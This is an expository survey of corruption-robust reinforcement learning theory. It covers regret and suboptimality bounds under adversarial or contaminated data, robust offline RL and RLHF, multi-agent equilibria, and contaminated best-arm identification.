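The weights q(s) depend on which states π visits, but the learner collects its data from the states πₜ visits. If the shop nearly always shows the ad on the landing page, it has almost no data from the product page, but mistakes there still count in full. Luo and others (2021) correct for this with a dilated bonus. Each state gets a bonus for uncertainty, which the learner passes back to the states that lead there, multiplying it by 1 + 1/H at each step. This makes the learner more likely to choose the link on the landing page when it has little data from the product page.

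Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, extend this approach. For stochastic losses with corruption, their regret is of order U + √(UC) plus a term that doesn't depend on the gap, where

U = H²S⁴A · ln²T / Δ_min.

Here Δ_min is the smallest gap of any action in any state, and C is the sum, over steps, of the largest change to any loss. The adversary must be weak. The learner updates its policy with backward passes through the steps, so it runs in polynomial time.

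The logarithmic bound is useful only for very long runs. In the earlier example of a reader who is engaged or bored over three steps, Δ_min is 0.05 and S is 5, counting the same condition at different steps as different states. For a million visits, U is about 43 million before constants, while no learner can lose more than 3 million. The same algorithm's worst-case bound is about √(H⁴S²AT), or 63,600 before logarithms, compared with 225,000 for showing only ads. The paper's main advance is on adversarial losses, where the bound shrinks if, for example, the best policy has a small total loss or the losses change little between episodes. Some regret remains even if the losses never change, because the learner still has to learn the transitions.

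Sometimes the learner sees only the total loss of an episode, such as the final test score after a course with many lessons. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives the first best-of-both-worlds algorithms for this setting with unknown transitions, again with a corruption term of √(UC). In the reader example, the worst-case bound is about 82,000 after rescaling to the same units, so seeing only the totals raises it by less than a third. On stochastic losses, regret is again of order ln²T divided by the smallest gap, apart from a factor polynomial in S and A.

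*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the results to heavy-tailed losses, requiring only that the average of |loss|^α is bounded for some known α between 1 and 2. On adversarial losses, the regret grows like T^(1/α) up to logarithms. For a million episodes, T^(1/α) is 10,000 when α = 1.5, compared with 1,000 when α = 2. In environments that satisfy the self-bounding constraint, including corrupted stochastic ones, the part of the regret that doesn't depend on corruption is logarithmic in T if the learner knows the transitions and of order ln²T if it doesn't. The unknown-transition result also needs a condition that limits how negative the losses can be.

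### Why adversarial transitions are hard

None of these algorithms can handle arbitrary transitions in every episode, and a combination lock shows why. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, construct an MDP with two actions and two states, 0 and 1, at each step after the first. It works as follows:

1. The adversary picks a secret string of H bits, x₁ to x_H, and keeps it for the whole run. In state w at step h, the correct action is w if x_h is 0 and the other action if x_h is 1.
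2. Before each episode, it flips a coin for each step to decide which of the two states is the good one.
3. A correct action in a good state leads to the next good state. After one mistake, the learner can't reach the final good state, which is the only place with a high reward.

A policy that uses the secret string succeeds in every episode, regardless of the coin flips. But the learner can't tell a good state from a bad one, because each is equally likely to be labelled 0 or 1. It gets no useful information until the final reward, so it has to guess the whole string correctly.

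This is a bandit with 2^H arms, only one of which is good. Regret against the best fixed policy is therefore at least of order min{√(2^H · T), T}. With twenty steps and a million episodes, the square root exceeds T, so every learner loses a constant fraction of the possible reward. Every ten additional steps multiply the number of episodes needed to avoid this by about a thousand.

The lower bound is consistent with the √T + C guarantee of Wei and colleagues because the adversary changes transitions in essentially every episode, which makes C at least proportional to T and the guarantee vacuous. Earlier work by Abbasi-Yadkori and others (2013) had shown only that the problem is computationally hard. Tian and colleagues show that it remains hard even with unlimited computing power.

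The same difficulty arises in a Markov game, where an opponent's actions also affect the next state. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that regret can be high even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. An opponent who remembers the whole episode can choose the next state as if it depended on a hidden condition. Even if this opponent follows one fixed policy, it can force regret of order min{T, 2^H} in a game with a constant number of states and actions. An opponent without memory can force regret of order min{T, 2^H}/H by picking at random among H simple policies.

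If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the exponential term disappears. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm with regret of order √(H⁴S²AT) against the best policy that depends only on the current state and step, even if the opponent changes its policy in every episode. After seeing the opponent's policy, the learner can work out how every policy of this kind would have done. Changing transitions are therefore so difficult because the learner can't see what they were. The result concerns the number of episodes, not computing time, and the paper also proves that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard in this setting.

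### Linear and general function classes

Most realistic problems have too many states to count visits to each one. In a linear MDP, the reward and the probability of every next state are linear in d features of the current state and action, so the expected sum of the reward and any estimate of the next state's value is linear in those features too. LSVI-UCB uses this to estimate the value of actions by ridge regression, working backwards from the last step.

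Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues also apply their layers to linear MDPs, with regret of order C√((d³ + dA)T) + C²√(dT), up to powers of H. For d = 10, A = 2 and a million episodes, ten of them corrupted, this bound is about 636,000, compared with about 31,600 for LSVI-UCB without corruption. Wei and colleagues use a variant of LSVI-UCB as the base algorithm for COBE, which reduces the bound to order √(d³T) + d·C_sq,∞, where C_sq,∞ is the squared measure. If each of the ten corruptions has size 1, C_sq,∞ is about 3,160 and the bound is about 63,200.

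Direct extensions of OFUL or LSVI-UCB can suffer regret of order √(CT) when C rounds are corrupted. Another algorithm for linear MDPs has regret of order √T + C, ignoring the feature dimension d and horizon H, but it relies on a computationally inefficient clipping method.

For general function classes, d gives way to the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Take a class of functions that might describe the rewards, and a tolerance ε. An action x is independent of earlier actions x₁, ..., xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

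√(Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε, but |f(x) − g(x)| > ε.

In other words, the functions nearly agree on every action the learner has tried but still disagree about x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each action is independent of the earlier ones, at a common tolerance of at least ε. It limits how often an action can surprise the learner.

The eluder dimension is K for K unrelated arms, and d up to a logarithmic factor for linear functions in d dimensions. It can be huge even for a class that looks simple. If exactly one of N actions has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the learner may need to try N − 1 actions to identify the good one, and the eluder dimension is N − 1. Treating each policy for the combination lock as an action gives an eluder dimension of 2^H − 1.

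In MDPs, the Bellman-eluder dimension applies the idea of the eluder dimension to Bellman errors, which are the differences between a state-action value and the value the Bellman equation gives for it. It considers these errors only on the distributions of states and actions that the learner can encounter. Wei and colleagues adapt the GOLF algorithm to MDPs in which this dimension is low and combine it with COBE, which gives regret of order √((1+C)T). The algorithm is computationally inefficient, and they left open whether regret of order √T + C is possible.

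The extension of uncertainty weighting by Ye, Xiong, Gu and Zhang does make the dependence on C additive for general function classes. Its measure of uncertainty is the largest value, over pairs of functions in the class, of

|f(x) − g(x)| / √(λ + Σᵢ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²),

where wᵢ is the weight of observation i. It is large if two functions that fit the data about equally well disagree about x. For K unrelated arms with full weights, it is the familiar 1/√(λ + n). In the MDP version, the learner runs a weighted regression at every step of the episode, so a false transition in a rarely visited state has little effect on the value estimates of the states before it.

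This approach estimates values directly. A model-based learner estimates the transition probabilities instead, usually by maximum likelihood, so weights designed for squared errors don't apply. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, Ye, He, Gu and Zhang (2024) define weights based on the total variation distance between the next-state distributions that different models predict. Their algorithm has regret of order √T + C, and they prove that the additive dependence on C is optimal.

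### When a fixed share of the data is false

If the adversary corrupts a fixed fraction ε of episodes, C in the bound of Wei and colleagues can reach 2HεT, and corruption adds about SA·C to the regret bound. For the two-state reader with ε = 0.01, this term is about 0.24 per visit before constants and further powers of H, while the best policy's reward is 1.4 per visit. With 100 states and 10 actions, the term is about 60 per visit, although the reward from a visit is at most 3.

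In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun (2021) obtain errors that depend differently on ε. Their strong adversary can change both rewards and transitions at every step of up to a fraction ε of the episodes. They prove that no algorithm can then guarantee a policy whose shortfall is smaller than order ε, however much data it has.

Natural policy gradient, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, already comes within order √ε of the optimal policy's value if the false rewards are bounded. At each step it estimates the value of actions by regression. Bounded corruption raises the regression's squared error by order ε, and the policy's shortfall grows like the square root of that error. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the method needs a filter that removes outliers, and the shortfall rises to order ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.01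 and ignoring constants, the lower bound is 0.01 and the two upper bounds are 0.1 and 0.32, so much better algorithms may exist.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, study Q-learning, which maintains a table Q(s, a) of estimated long-term rewards. Their setting has no episodes, and a reward k steps in the future is weighted by γ^k, for a discount factor γ below 1. At each step, there is a probability ε_R that the adversary may replace the reward and a probability ε_Y that it may replace the observed next state. The adversary knows the history and can choose any false reward, but it cannot control when it gets these opportunities.

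Ordinary Q-learning updates the table after every observation, so a single enormous false reward can ruin an entry. The robust version works in batches:

1. It keeps the table fixed for a batch of observations. For each state and action, it collects the observed rewards and, for each observed next state, the highest value in the table.
2. It estimates the average reward with a trimmed mean. Half of the rewards determine a lower and an upper cutoff, and the learner averages the other half after moving any value outside the cutoffs to the nearest one.
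3. It averages the next-state values after clipping them to a known range.
4. It updates every entry of the table once and starts a new batch.

With high probability, the largest error in the final table consists of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term that more data cannot remove, of order

max{ σ√ε_R/(1 − γ), σ·ε_Y/(1 − γ)² },

where σ is a bound on the mean rewards and on their standard deviations. False rewards enter through a square root because genuine rewards may have heavy tails, and a trimmed mean can't always distinguish a rare genuine value from a false one. The next-state values have a known range, so their error is proportional to ε_Y. However, their range grows like 1/(1 − γ), and errors accumulate over future steps, which gives the square in the denominator.

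Suppose rewards are at most 1, σ is 1 and both corruption rates are 1 per cent. With γ = 0.9, both expressions equal 1, and the largest possible long-term reward is 10. With γ = 0.99, the reward expression is 10 and the state expression is 100, which is also the largest possible long-term reward. State corruption therefore matters much more for learners that plan far ahead.

When only rewards are corrupted, the remaining error matches a known lower bound. Earlier upper bounds had an additional factor that grew as the least-visited state-action pair became rarer. Batching removes this factor because coin flips determine when the adversary can interfere, so about the same share of the data is corrupted for every state-action pair. An adversary that could choose when to interfere might concentrate on the rarest pairs.

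In simulations with 100 states and 40 actions, Maity and Mitra replaced corrupted rewards with −1,000,000, while genuine mean rewards were at most 10. Ordinary Q-learning failed even at a corruption rate of 0.1 per cent, which lowers the average recorded reward by about 1,000. The robust version stayed close to the correct Q-table even at 20 per cent, although the trimmed mean used in the proof requires a rate below about 8 per cent. The learner must also know the corruption rates. The data comes from a fixed policy that visits every state and action often enough, so the result does not address how to explore.

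## Offline reinforcement learning from contaminated data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset of N records and must output a policy without trying any actions itself. Each record (s, a, r, s′) contains a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. Hospitals and makers of self-driving cars have plenty of such data, and an inexperienced learner that experimented on patients or in traffic could kill people.

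An offline learner takes no actions while it learns, so there is no regret to add up. Researchers instead measure the suboptimality of the policy π̂ that the learner returns,

SubOpt = V^π̃ − V^π̂,

where π̃ is a comparator, usually the best policy, and both values refer to the uncorrupted MDP.

Online learners such as BARBAR recover from an attack by collecting more data. An offline learner can't retry a suspicious action, and a larger dataset doesn't remove the error caused by corruption if the adversary controls a fixed share of the data.

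*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) began the theoretical study of this problem. Its adversary inspects all N records and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary ones, including false states and actions. This adversary is stronger than Huber's model, which corrupts samples at random.

### Coverage and pessimism

How well an offline learner can do depends on which states and actions the data covers. Suppose the MDP is linear in d features φ(s, a), and let ν be the distribution of state–action pairs in the clean data. The data has full coverage if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν, the average of φφᵀ under ν, is at least some ξ > 0. In the tabular case, where each pair has its own feature, the largest valid ξ is the probability of the rarest pair under ν. If feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d.

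Full coverage is a strong assumption, because real datasets come from people who avoided bad actions. A weaker condition requires coverage only of a good policy π̃. The relative condition number

κ = max over w of (wᵀΣ_π̃ w) / (wᵀΣ_ν w)

compares the features that π̃ encounters with those in the data. Without shared features, it is the largest ratio between how often π̃ reaches a state–action pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. If a site showed ad A to 2 per cent of visitors and ad B to 98 per cent, then ξ is 0.02. The policy of always showing B has a κ of about 1.02, while always showing A has a κ of 50.

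Under partial coverage, an offline learner should be pessimistic about actions with little data. Suppose a third ad was shown three times in the data and got three clicks. An online learner can be optimistic about it, because a few more showings will reveal its true click rate. An offline learner that picks this ad will show it to everyone, with no chance to correct the choice if it is wrong. It should therefore subtract an uncertainty bonus from the estimated click rate, whereas UCB adds one.

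The standard guarantee for pessimism requires that the bonus Γ_h(s, a) be at least as large as the learner's estimation error at every state, action and step. The learner then never overestimates its own policy. It underestimates the comparator by at most twice the comparator's expected bonuses, and it returns the policy with the highest estimate. Together these give

SubOpt ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π̃[Γ_h(s, a)].

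Only the states and actions that the comparator visits count in this bound, so gaps in the data elsewhere do no harm.

### Why the error grows with the number of features

Suppose a dataset has a million records of ten ads and ε is 0.01, so the adversary can change 10,000 records. The ad with the fewest records has at most 100,000, so the adversary can move its recorded click rate by at least 10 percentage points. Suppose this ad has 100,000 records and a recorded rate of 50 per cent, and the best other ad has a rate of 45 per cent. Either the data is genuine, or the adversary has added 10,000 clicks to an ad whose true rate is 40 per cent. The learner can't tell which, so whichever of the two ads it chooses, it loses an expected 0.05 clicks per visitor in one of these cases.

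With d ads, the rarest one makes up at most 1/d of the data, so an adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of all records can corrupt a fraction dε of that ad's records and cause a loss of order dε. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to MDPs in which the learner can repeatedly collect the reward whose records were corrupted until the episode ends, and prove a lower bound of order dHε. No learner can do better on every linear MDP, however much data it has. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose in advance how often to record each action.

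In robust estimation of a single mean, the error from contamination need not grow with the dimension. The factor d appears here because the learner estimates up to d separate rewards from one dataset, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. With a hundred ads and ε = 0.01, it can replace every record of the rarest ad.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, R-LSVI, solves the Bellman equation backwards from the last step, like LSVI-UCB, but uses a regression method that tolerates false samples:

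1. It splits the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode, and sets the estimated value after the last step to zero.
2. At step h, starting with the last, it computes the target r + V̂_{h+1}(s′) for every record in part h.
3. It fits weights ŵ_h to these targets by robust linear regression on the features φ(s, a).
4. It sets Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a) and clips the result to the range of possible values.
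5. In each state it chooses the action with the highest Q̂_h, records that value as V̂_h, and moves on to the step before.

Splitting the data in the first step makes V̂_{h+1} independent of the data used at step h, which simplifies the proof and improves the dependence on d. The paper allows any regression method whose error is within certain limits.

With full coverage, the learner can set the bonus to zero. If reward noise is small compared with H, its suboptimality then has one term that shrinks like 1/√N and another of order H³ε/ξ that does not shrink as N grows. With the best possible coverage, ξ is of order 1/d, so the second term is of order dH³ε, a factor of H² above the lower bound.

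Without full coverage, the learner needs a bonus. The regression guarantee then bounds only the average squared error over the data, at order ε, so the error at a particular state and action is of order √ε times a factor that grows as its features become rarer in the data. The remaining suboptimality is about H²d√(κε). The comparator can be any policy with a finite κ, so with enough data and little contamination, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data covers.

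The earlier website example, in which the reader is either engaged or bored, has three steps and four state–action pairs, so H = 3 and d = 4. The best possible value is 1.4. With ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.12 before constants, the full-coverage bound is 1.08, and the partial-coverage bound is 3.6√κ, which exceeds the value of any policy. With ε = 0.0001, the lower bound is 0.0012, the full-coverage bound is 0.011, and the partial-coverage bound is 0.36√κ.

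It is unclear whether the square root is necessary. Without shared features, the bonus in the online algorithm of Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues is Hε/ν(s, a) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν(s, a) of the data, while the new bonus is H√(ε/ν(s, a)). With ε = 0.01 and H = 1, the old bonus is 0.1 and the new one 0.32 for a pair with a tenth of the data, and they are 10 and 3.2 for a pair with a thousandth. In a simulation with a million samples and three features, the old bonus grew rapidly as one direction became rare, while the new bonus and the largest error an adversary could cause both stayed bounded. Neither bonus was tight throughout, and Zhang and colleagues expect that improving √ε will take a new bonus.

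### Two worlds with the same dataset

The bonus in R-LSVI depends on ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, a learner has to be told ε. Suppose a site hands the learner these million records:

| Ad | Records | Recorded clicks | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 15,000 | 75% |
| B | 980,000 | 490,000 | 50% |

Two situations could have produced this table. In the first, nobody has tampered with the data and A has a click rate of 75 per cent. In the second, A has a click rate of 25 per cent and received about 5,000 clicks, but an adversary with ε = 0.01 changed 10,000 of its other 15,000 records into clicks.

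1. A learner whose suboptimality goes to zero on clean data must choose A when it sees this table, because the first world is possible.
2. The same learner also chooses A in the second world, where it loses 25 clicks per hundred visitors.
3. With ten million records, every number in the table is ten times as large, including the adversary's budget, and the learner is no wiser.

The adversary can do more damage with a rarer ad. If A makes up only 1 per cent of the records, a recorded rate of 100 per cent is consistent with a true rate of zero, and the loss is 50 clicks per hundred visitors. This leads to the theorem that, for any learner whose suboptimality vanishes on clean data and for any ε up to 1/2, there is a problem on which contamination causes a suboptimality of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/4. The probability is below 1 because chance sometimes produces data that would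 take more than εN changes to disguise.

A learner that knows ε = 0.01 can work out the worst case for each ad, which is 25 per cent for A and 49 per cent for B, and choose B. This choice is nearly optimal in the second world and loses 25 points in the first. Knowing ε lets the learner choose the ad with reliable data, but not determine which world it is in. The guarantee allows for the loss in the first world because A, with a κ of 50, is poorly covered there.

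Under full coverage, R-LSVI doesn't require the value of ε, provided that its regression method doesn't either. The theorem's bound is proportional to ε/ξ. In the table, ξ is 0.02, so ε/ξ is 0.5 and the loss of 0.25 is within the bound.

An online learner could settle the question by showing each ad to half of the visitors. An adversary that controls 1 per cent of the records could then move A's recorded rate by at most 2 percentage points. COBE also needs to choose actions, because it finds a suitable corruption level by comparing the rewards of its copies.

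### Weighting a whole dataset at once

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures corruption by a total instead of a fraction. The adversary acts while the data is being collected. It sees the state and the collector's action and may then change the reward and the next state, which also affects the rest of the episode. The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum, over n episodes and H steps, of the change to the Bellman operator at the recorded state–action pairs. Changes to actions the collector did not take don't count, so ζ is the offline counterpart of the strong measure C. Rewards add up to at most 1 per episode.

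Online, CW-OFUL can set the weight of each observation as it arrives. An offline dataset arrives all at once, so the uncertainty of each record depends on the weights of all the others. Ye and colleagues break the circle by iteration:

1. The learner gives every record i the divisor σᵢ² = 1, where the record's weight in the regression is 1/σᵢ².
2. With the current weights, it computes each record's uncertainty by the measure that Ye, Xiong, Gu and Zhang use online, but with the sum running over the whole dataset instead of past observations only.
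3. It sets σᵢ² to the uncertainty divided by a threshold α, or to 1 if that is larger.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no σᵢ² more than doubles.

The divisors can only grow, because smaller weights make every record more uncertain. They also cannot exceed a fixed limit, so the procedure stops. The final weights are within a factor of two of the ideal ones, which is enough for the proof.

Suppose an ad that shares no features with others has 100 records, the constant λ in the uncertainty measure is 1, and α is 0.01. The divisor rises from 1 to about 10, then 30, then 48, where the iteration stops. The 100 records then count for about two. An ad with 100,000 records keeps full weights because its uncertainty of 0.003 is below the threshold. The small ad's average reward does not change, since all its records have the same weight. But the learner becomes less confident in that average, so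 the pessimistic bonus grows from 0.1 to about 0.57 times the confidence radius.

The learner then runs pessimistic value iteration with these weights, an algorithm called CR-PEVI. In linear MDPs with well-explored data, its suboptimality is of order

H·d^1.5/√n + dζ/n.

Ye and colleagues adapt the lower bound for contaminated data to show that no learner can improve on the term dζ/n, even if it knows ζ. With d = 10 features, n = 1,000,000 episodes and ζ = 1,000, this term is 0.01. In the same units, the partial-coverage bound for R-LSVI is d√(ζ/n), or 0.32.

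This comparison overstates the advantage of CR-PEVI. "Well-explored" means that the data cover every direction of feature space, and with such data the error of R-LSVI is also linear in the amount of contamination. The general theorem for CR-PEVI assumes only that the data cover the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient includes the weights, and the paper bounds that coefficient only for well-explored data. The extension to nonlinear function classes is the clearer advance.

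CR-PEVI also requires ζ as an input, because it sets α proportional to 1/ζ. Choosing α of order 1/√n instead keeps the error at the same order as with clean data for any ζ up to √n. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because √n corruptions are a vanishing fraction of the data. Deep networks only approximate these regressions. According to *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), even a deep offline learner built for robustness loses much of its performance when observations are corrupted.

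### More features than samples

All of these bounds contain a power of d, so they are useless when there are more features than episodes. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika et al., 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. The adversary can replace up to a fraction ε of the episodes.

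With full coverage, R-LSVI still works if the learner uses a sparse regression method. Contamination then adds error of order H³s√ε/ξ, and d appears only in logarithmic factors in the clean term. The constant ξ need not shrink with d because the paper bounds each coordinate of the feature vector rather than the vector's norm.

Tran and colleagues show that when the data covers only a good policy, the standard proof for an algorithm with the usual pessimistic bonus no longer gives a useful bound. They don't show that the algorithm itself must do badly. The estimated and true weights each involve at most s features, so their difference involves at most 2s. The learner doesn't know which 2s, so to be safe it must use the worst set for each state and action. For example, if visitors have a thousand yes-or-no features and five matter, the learner allows for errors in a different set of ten features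 for every visitor, although only one set of ten can be wrong.

Their alternative is an actor–critic method, which alternates between two parts:

1. The actor proposes a policy.
2. The critic considers all sparse value estimates that agree with the robust regressions, within a tolerance, and picks the one that gives this policy the lowest value in the starting state.
3. The actor raises the probability of the actions that this estimate favours, and the cycle repeats.

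The critic needs to be pessimistic only about the policy's value in the starting state. Value iteration needs estimates that are pessimistic everywhere, because it chooses its policy after computing them and tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated.

The error from contamination is of order H³√(κsε). With H = 1, s = 5, κ = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.32, but it would be 45 if s were replaced by d = 100,000. Learning is slow even on clean data because the other main term shrinks only like N^(−1/4). After 10,000 episodes, that term is still about 0.47, ignoring logarithmic factors.

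The regression behind this result is computationally intractable. A polynomial-time regression raises the error to H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4), which in the same example is 1.0, the largest possible loss. Even then, the critic has to search over sparse weight vectors, and no polynomial-time method for that search is known.

### Contaminated human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to tune language models, learns a reward function from people's choices between two outcomes, which are often easier to give than scores. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) studies an offline version. Each record holds two trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and a person's choice between them. The probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is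 its total reward minus that of the second. An adversary may alter a fraction ε of the records by reversing the choice or falsifying the trajectories.

The learner first estimates the rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. It fits a reward function, sets aside the ε share of comparisons that are least likely under that function, refits to the rest, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 viewers prefer film A to film B, and an adversary reverses 50 of the answers, leaving 850 for A and 150 for B. Trimming 5 per cent removes 50 answers for B, which puts A's share at 89.5 per cent, close to the true 90. On clean data, the same trimming would overestimate A's share at 94.7 per cent. If the trajectories themselves are false, the learner must also filter out records with outlying features.

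It then forms a set of plausible reward functions around the estimate and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable one, using a robust offline learner such as R-LSVI as a subroutine. The remaining error depends on the coverage of the data. The table shows only the part that depends on ε, for a failure probability of 0.01, and omits powers of H and d, coverage constants and other factors.

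| Coverage | Dependence on ε | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: every direction of feature space | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.185 | 0.0037 |
| Low relative condition number: the directions a good policy visits | ε^(1/4) | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| The same, and the good policy's average features are well covered | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The rate ε^(1 − o(1)) means ε times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. At 1 per cent contamination this factor is about 18, which makes the first row worse than the third. The full-coverage bound also has a factor of e^(2L), where L is an upper bound on the length of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H. With H = 10 steps, this factor can reach about 560.

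The fourth root comes from the search for the least favourable reward function. The learner moves step by step towards rewards that lower the best achievable value, so it needs the slope of that value. R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimated value with an error of order √ε, and estimating the slope from such values introduces another square root. Mandal and colleagues therefore design a robust learner that also returns the average features its policy encounters, which equal the slope. The resulting square-root bound also requires less data, about 10⁸ comparisons instead of 10¹¹ with ten features, ε = 0.01 and all other factors set to 1.

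### Several agents

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the problem to n agents, each with its own preferences over the same pairs of trajectories. They aim to find a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, and measure error by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

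Learning an equilibrium requires data that covers both the equilibrium and every change that a single agent could make from it, a condition called unilateral coverage. Suppose two shops sell the same product and the records show only weeks in which both charged a high price. The learner can't tell from these records whether one shop would gain by undercutting the other, so it can't tell whether high prices are an equilibrium.

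The learner estimates each agent's rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood. For every joint policy, it subtracts a pessimistic estimate of what each agent earns under that policy from an optimistic estimate of what the agent could earn by deviating. It returns the joint policy for which these differences, summed over agents, are smallest. The Nash gap is of order nε^(1−o(1)) under full coverage and n√ε under unilateral coverage, leaving out H, d and the coverage constants.

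Checking every joint policy is infeasible except in tiny games, but a coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal may coordinate the agents, and no agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Nika and colleagues give an algorithm for finding one that keeps the n√ε rate under unilateral coverage. Its running time is quasi-polynomial (slightly more than polynomial) in the dataset size and the number of features.

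In both single-agent and multi-agent settings, known lower bounds on the error are linear in ε, while the best upper bounds under partial coverage grow like √ε. Nika and colleagues leave open whether weaker coverage makes a larger error unavoidable.

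## Finding the best arm from contaminated samples

A site owner who tests ten ads for a month and then shows the winner for a year cares mainly about picking the right ad, and little about the clicks lost during the test. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification. As in offline learning, only the final choice counts, but here the learner decides which ads to sample.

How a learner should sample depends on its goal. With click rates of 50 and 40 per cent and a million visitors, UCB shows the weaker ad at most about 11,000 times, because each showing loses clicks. A learner that only has to name the better ad can show both equally often, which loses 50,000 clicks but gives much more evidence about the weaker ad.

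The problem has two standard versions. In the fixed-confidence version, the learner tries to identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ using as few samples as possible. In the fixed-budget version, it has T rounds and tries to minimize the probability of naming a wrong arm.

### How large a gap contamination can hide

Suppose each sample is false with probability ε. An ad with true click rate μ can then have any recorded rate from (1 − ε)μ to (1 − ε)μ + ε, depending on what the false samples show. Conversely, if the recorded rate is m, the true rate can be anywhere from (m − ε)/(1 − ε) to m/(1 − ε). Even the midpoint of this range can be wrong by

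U = ε / (2(1 − ε)),

and more samples do not reduce this bias.

For ε = 0.05, U is about 0.026. An ad with a recorded rate of 47.5 per cent may have a true rate anywhere between 44.7 and 50 per cent. The adversary can give two ads with true rates of 44.7 and 50 per cent the same recorded rate, so contamination can hide any gap up to 2U, which is about 0.053. The same limit applies to any rewards between 0 and 1. When the gap is larger, the better ad always has the higher recorded rate in the long run.

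This calculation assumes that the false samples are chosen at random. An adversary that chooses them by their value can do more harm while still falsifying 5 per cent of each ad's samples. It can change clicks on the better ad to non-clicks and non-clicks on the other ad to clicks, which moves each rate by 5 percentage points and raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.10.

### Comparing medians

In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) look for the arm with the highest median, because a single enormous value can badly distort an average. Suppose a learner has 1,000 samples of an arm, of which 50 are false and enormous. The median is about the 500th smallest value, which is also the 500th smallest of the 950 genuine ones. The false values have therefore moved it from the 50th percentile of the genuine rewards to about the 52.6th, and no other choice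 of 50 false values could raise it further.

This shifts the median itself less when the genuine rewards cluster more closely around it. If they are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the shift is 0.026, the same as U above. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a survey of academic salaries. If salaries lie between zero and a million dollars and a tenth of the answers are false, the average can be wrong by about 100,000 dollars, but if the true salaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the median moves by at most about 2,800 dollars.

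The paper considers three adversaries, all of which falsify each sample with probability ε.

- An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of the false values in advance.
- A prescient adversary picks the false values after seeing all genuine rewards, past and future, and which samples it will be able to falsify.
- A malicious adversary can also make falsification more likely for some rewards than for others.

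The prescient adversary cannot move the median further than the oblivious one can, because false values at the extremes already move it as far as possible. The malicious adversary can move it about twice as far. In the example with 1,000 samples, this adversary replaces 50 rewards from below the median with enormous ones, which moves the median to the 55th percentile of the original rewards.

The simplest algorithm samples every arm equally often and picks the one with the highest median. The number of samples it needs depends on the effective gap Δ̃, which is the true gap minus the biases of the two arms. For K arms whose rewards are uniformly distributed over intervals of length 1, about 8 ln(2K/δ)/Δ̃² samples per arm are enough against an oblivious or prescient adversary. The following table is for two such arms with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

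| Gap between medians | Clean data | Oblivious or prescient | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,200 per arm | 2,200 per arm | 5,100 per arm |
| 0.10 | 4,800 per arm | 21,400 per arm | Impossible |
| 0.06 | 13,300 per arm | 883,000 per arm | Impossible |

To choose the number of samples in advance, the learner must know roughly how small the gap is. An elimination algorithm doesn't need to know this. It first takes some samples of every arm, because the guarantee for the median holds only above a minimum sample size, and then drops arms whose medians fall too far behind. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is the sum of 1/(effective gap)² over the inferior arms, plus the initial samples. Altschuler and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order.

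The elimination algorithm assumes that all effective gaps are positive, which the learner cannot check from contaminated data. If the assumption fails, the simple algorithm still returns an arm whose median is within about 2U of the best. For rewards spread over intervals of length 1, the loss at 5 per cent contamination is at most about 0.053, plus a sampling error that the learner can make arbitrarily small.

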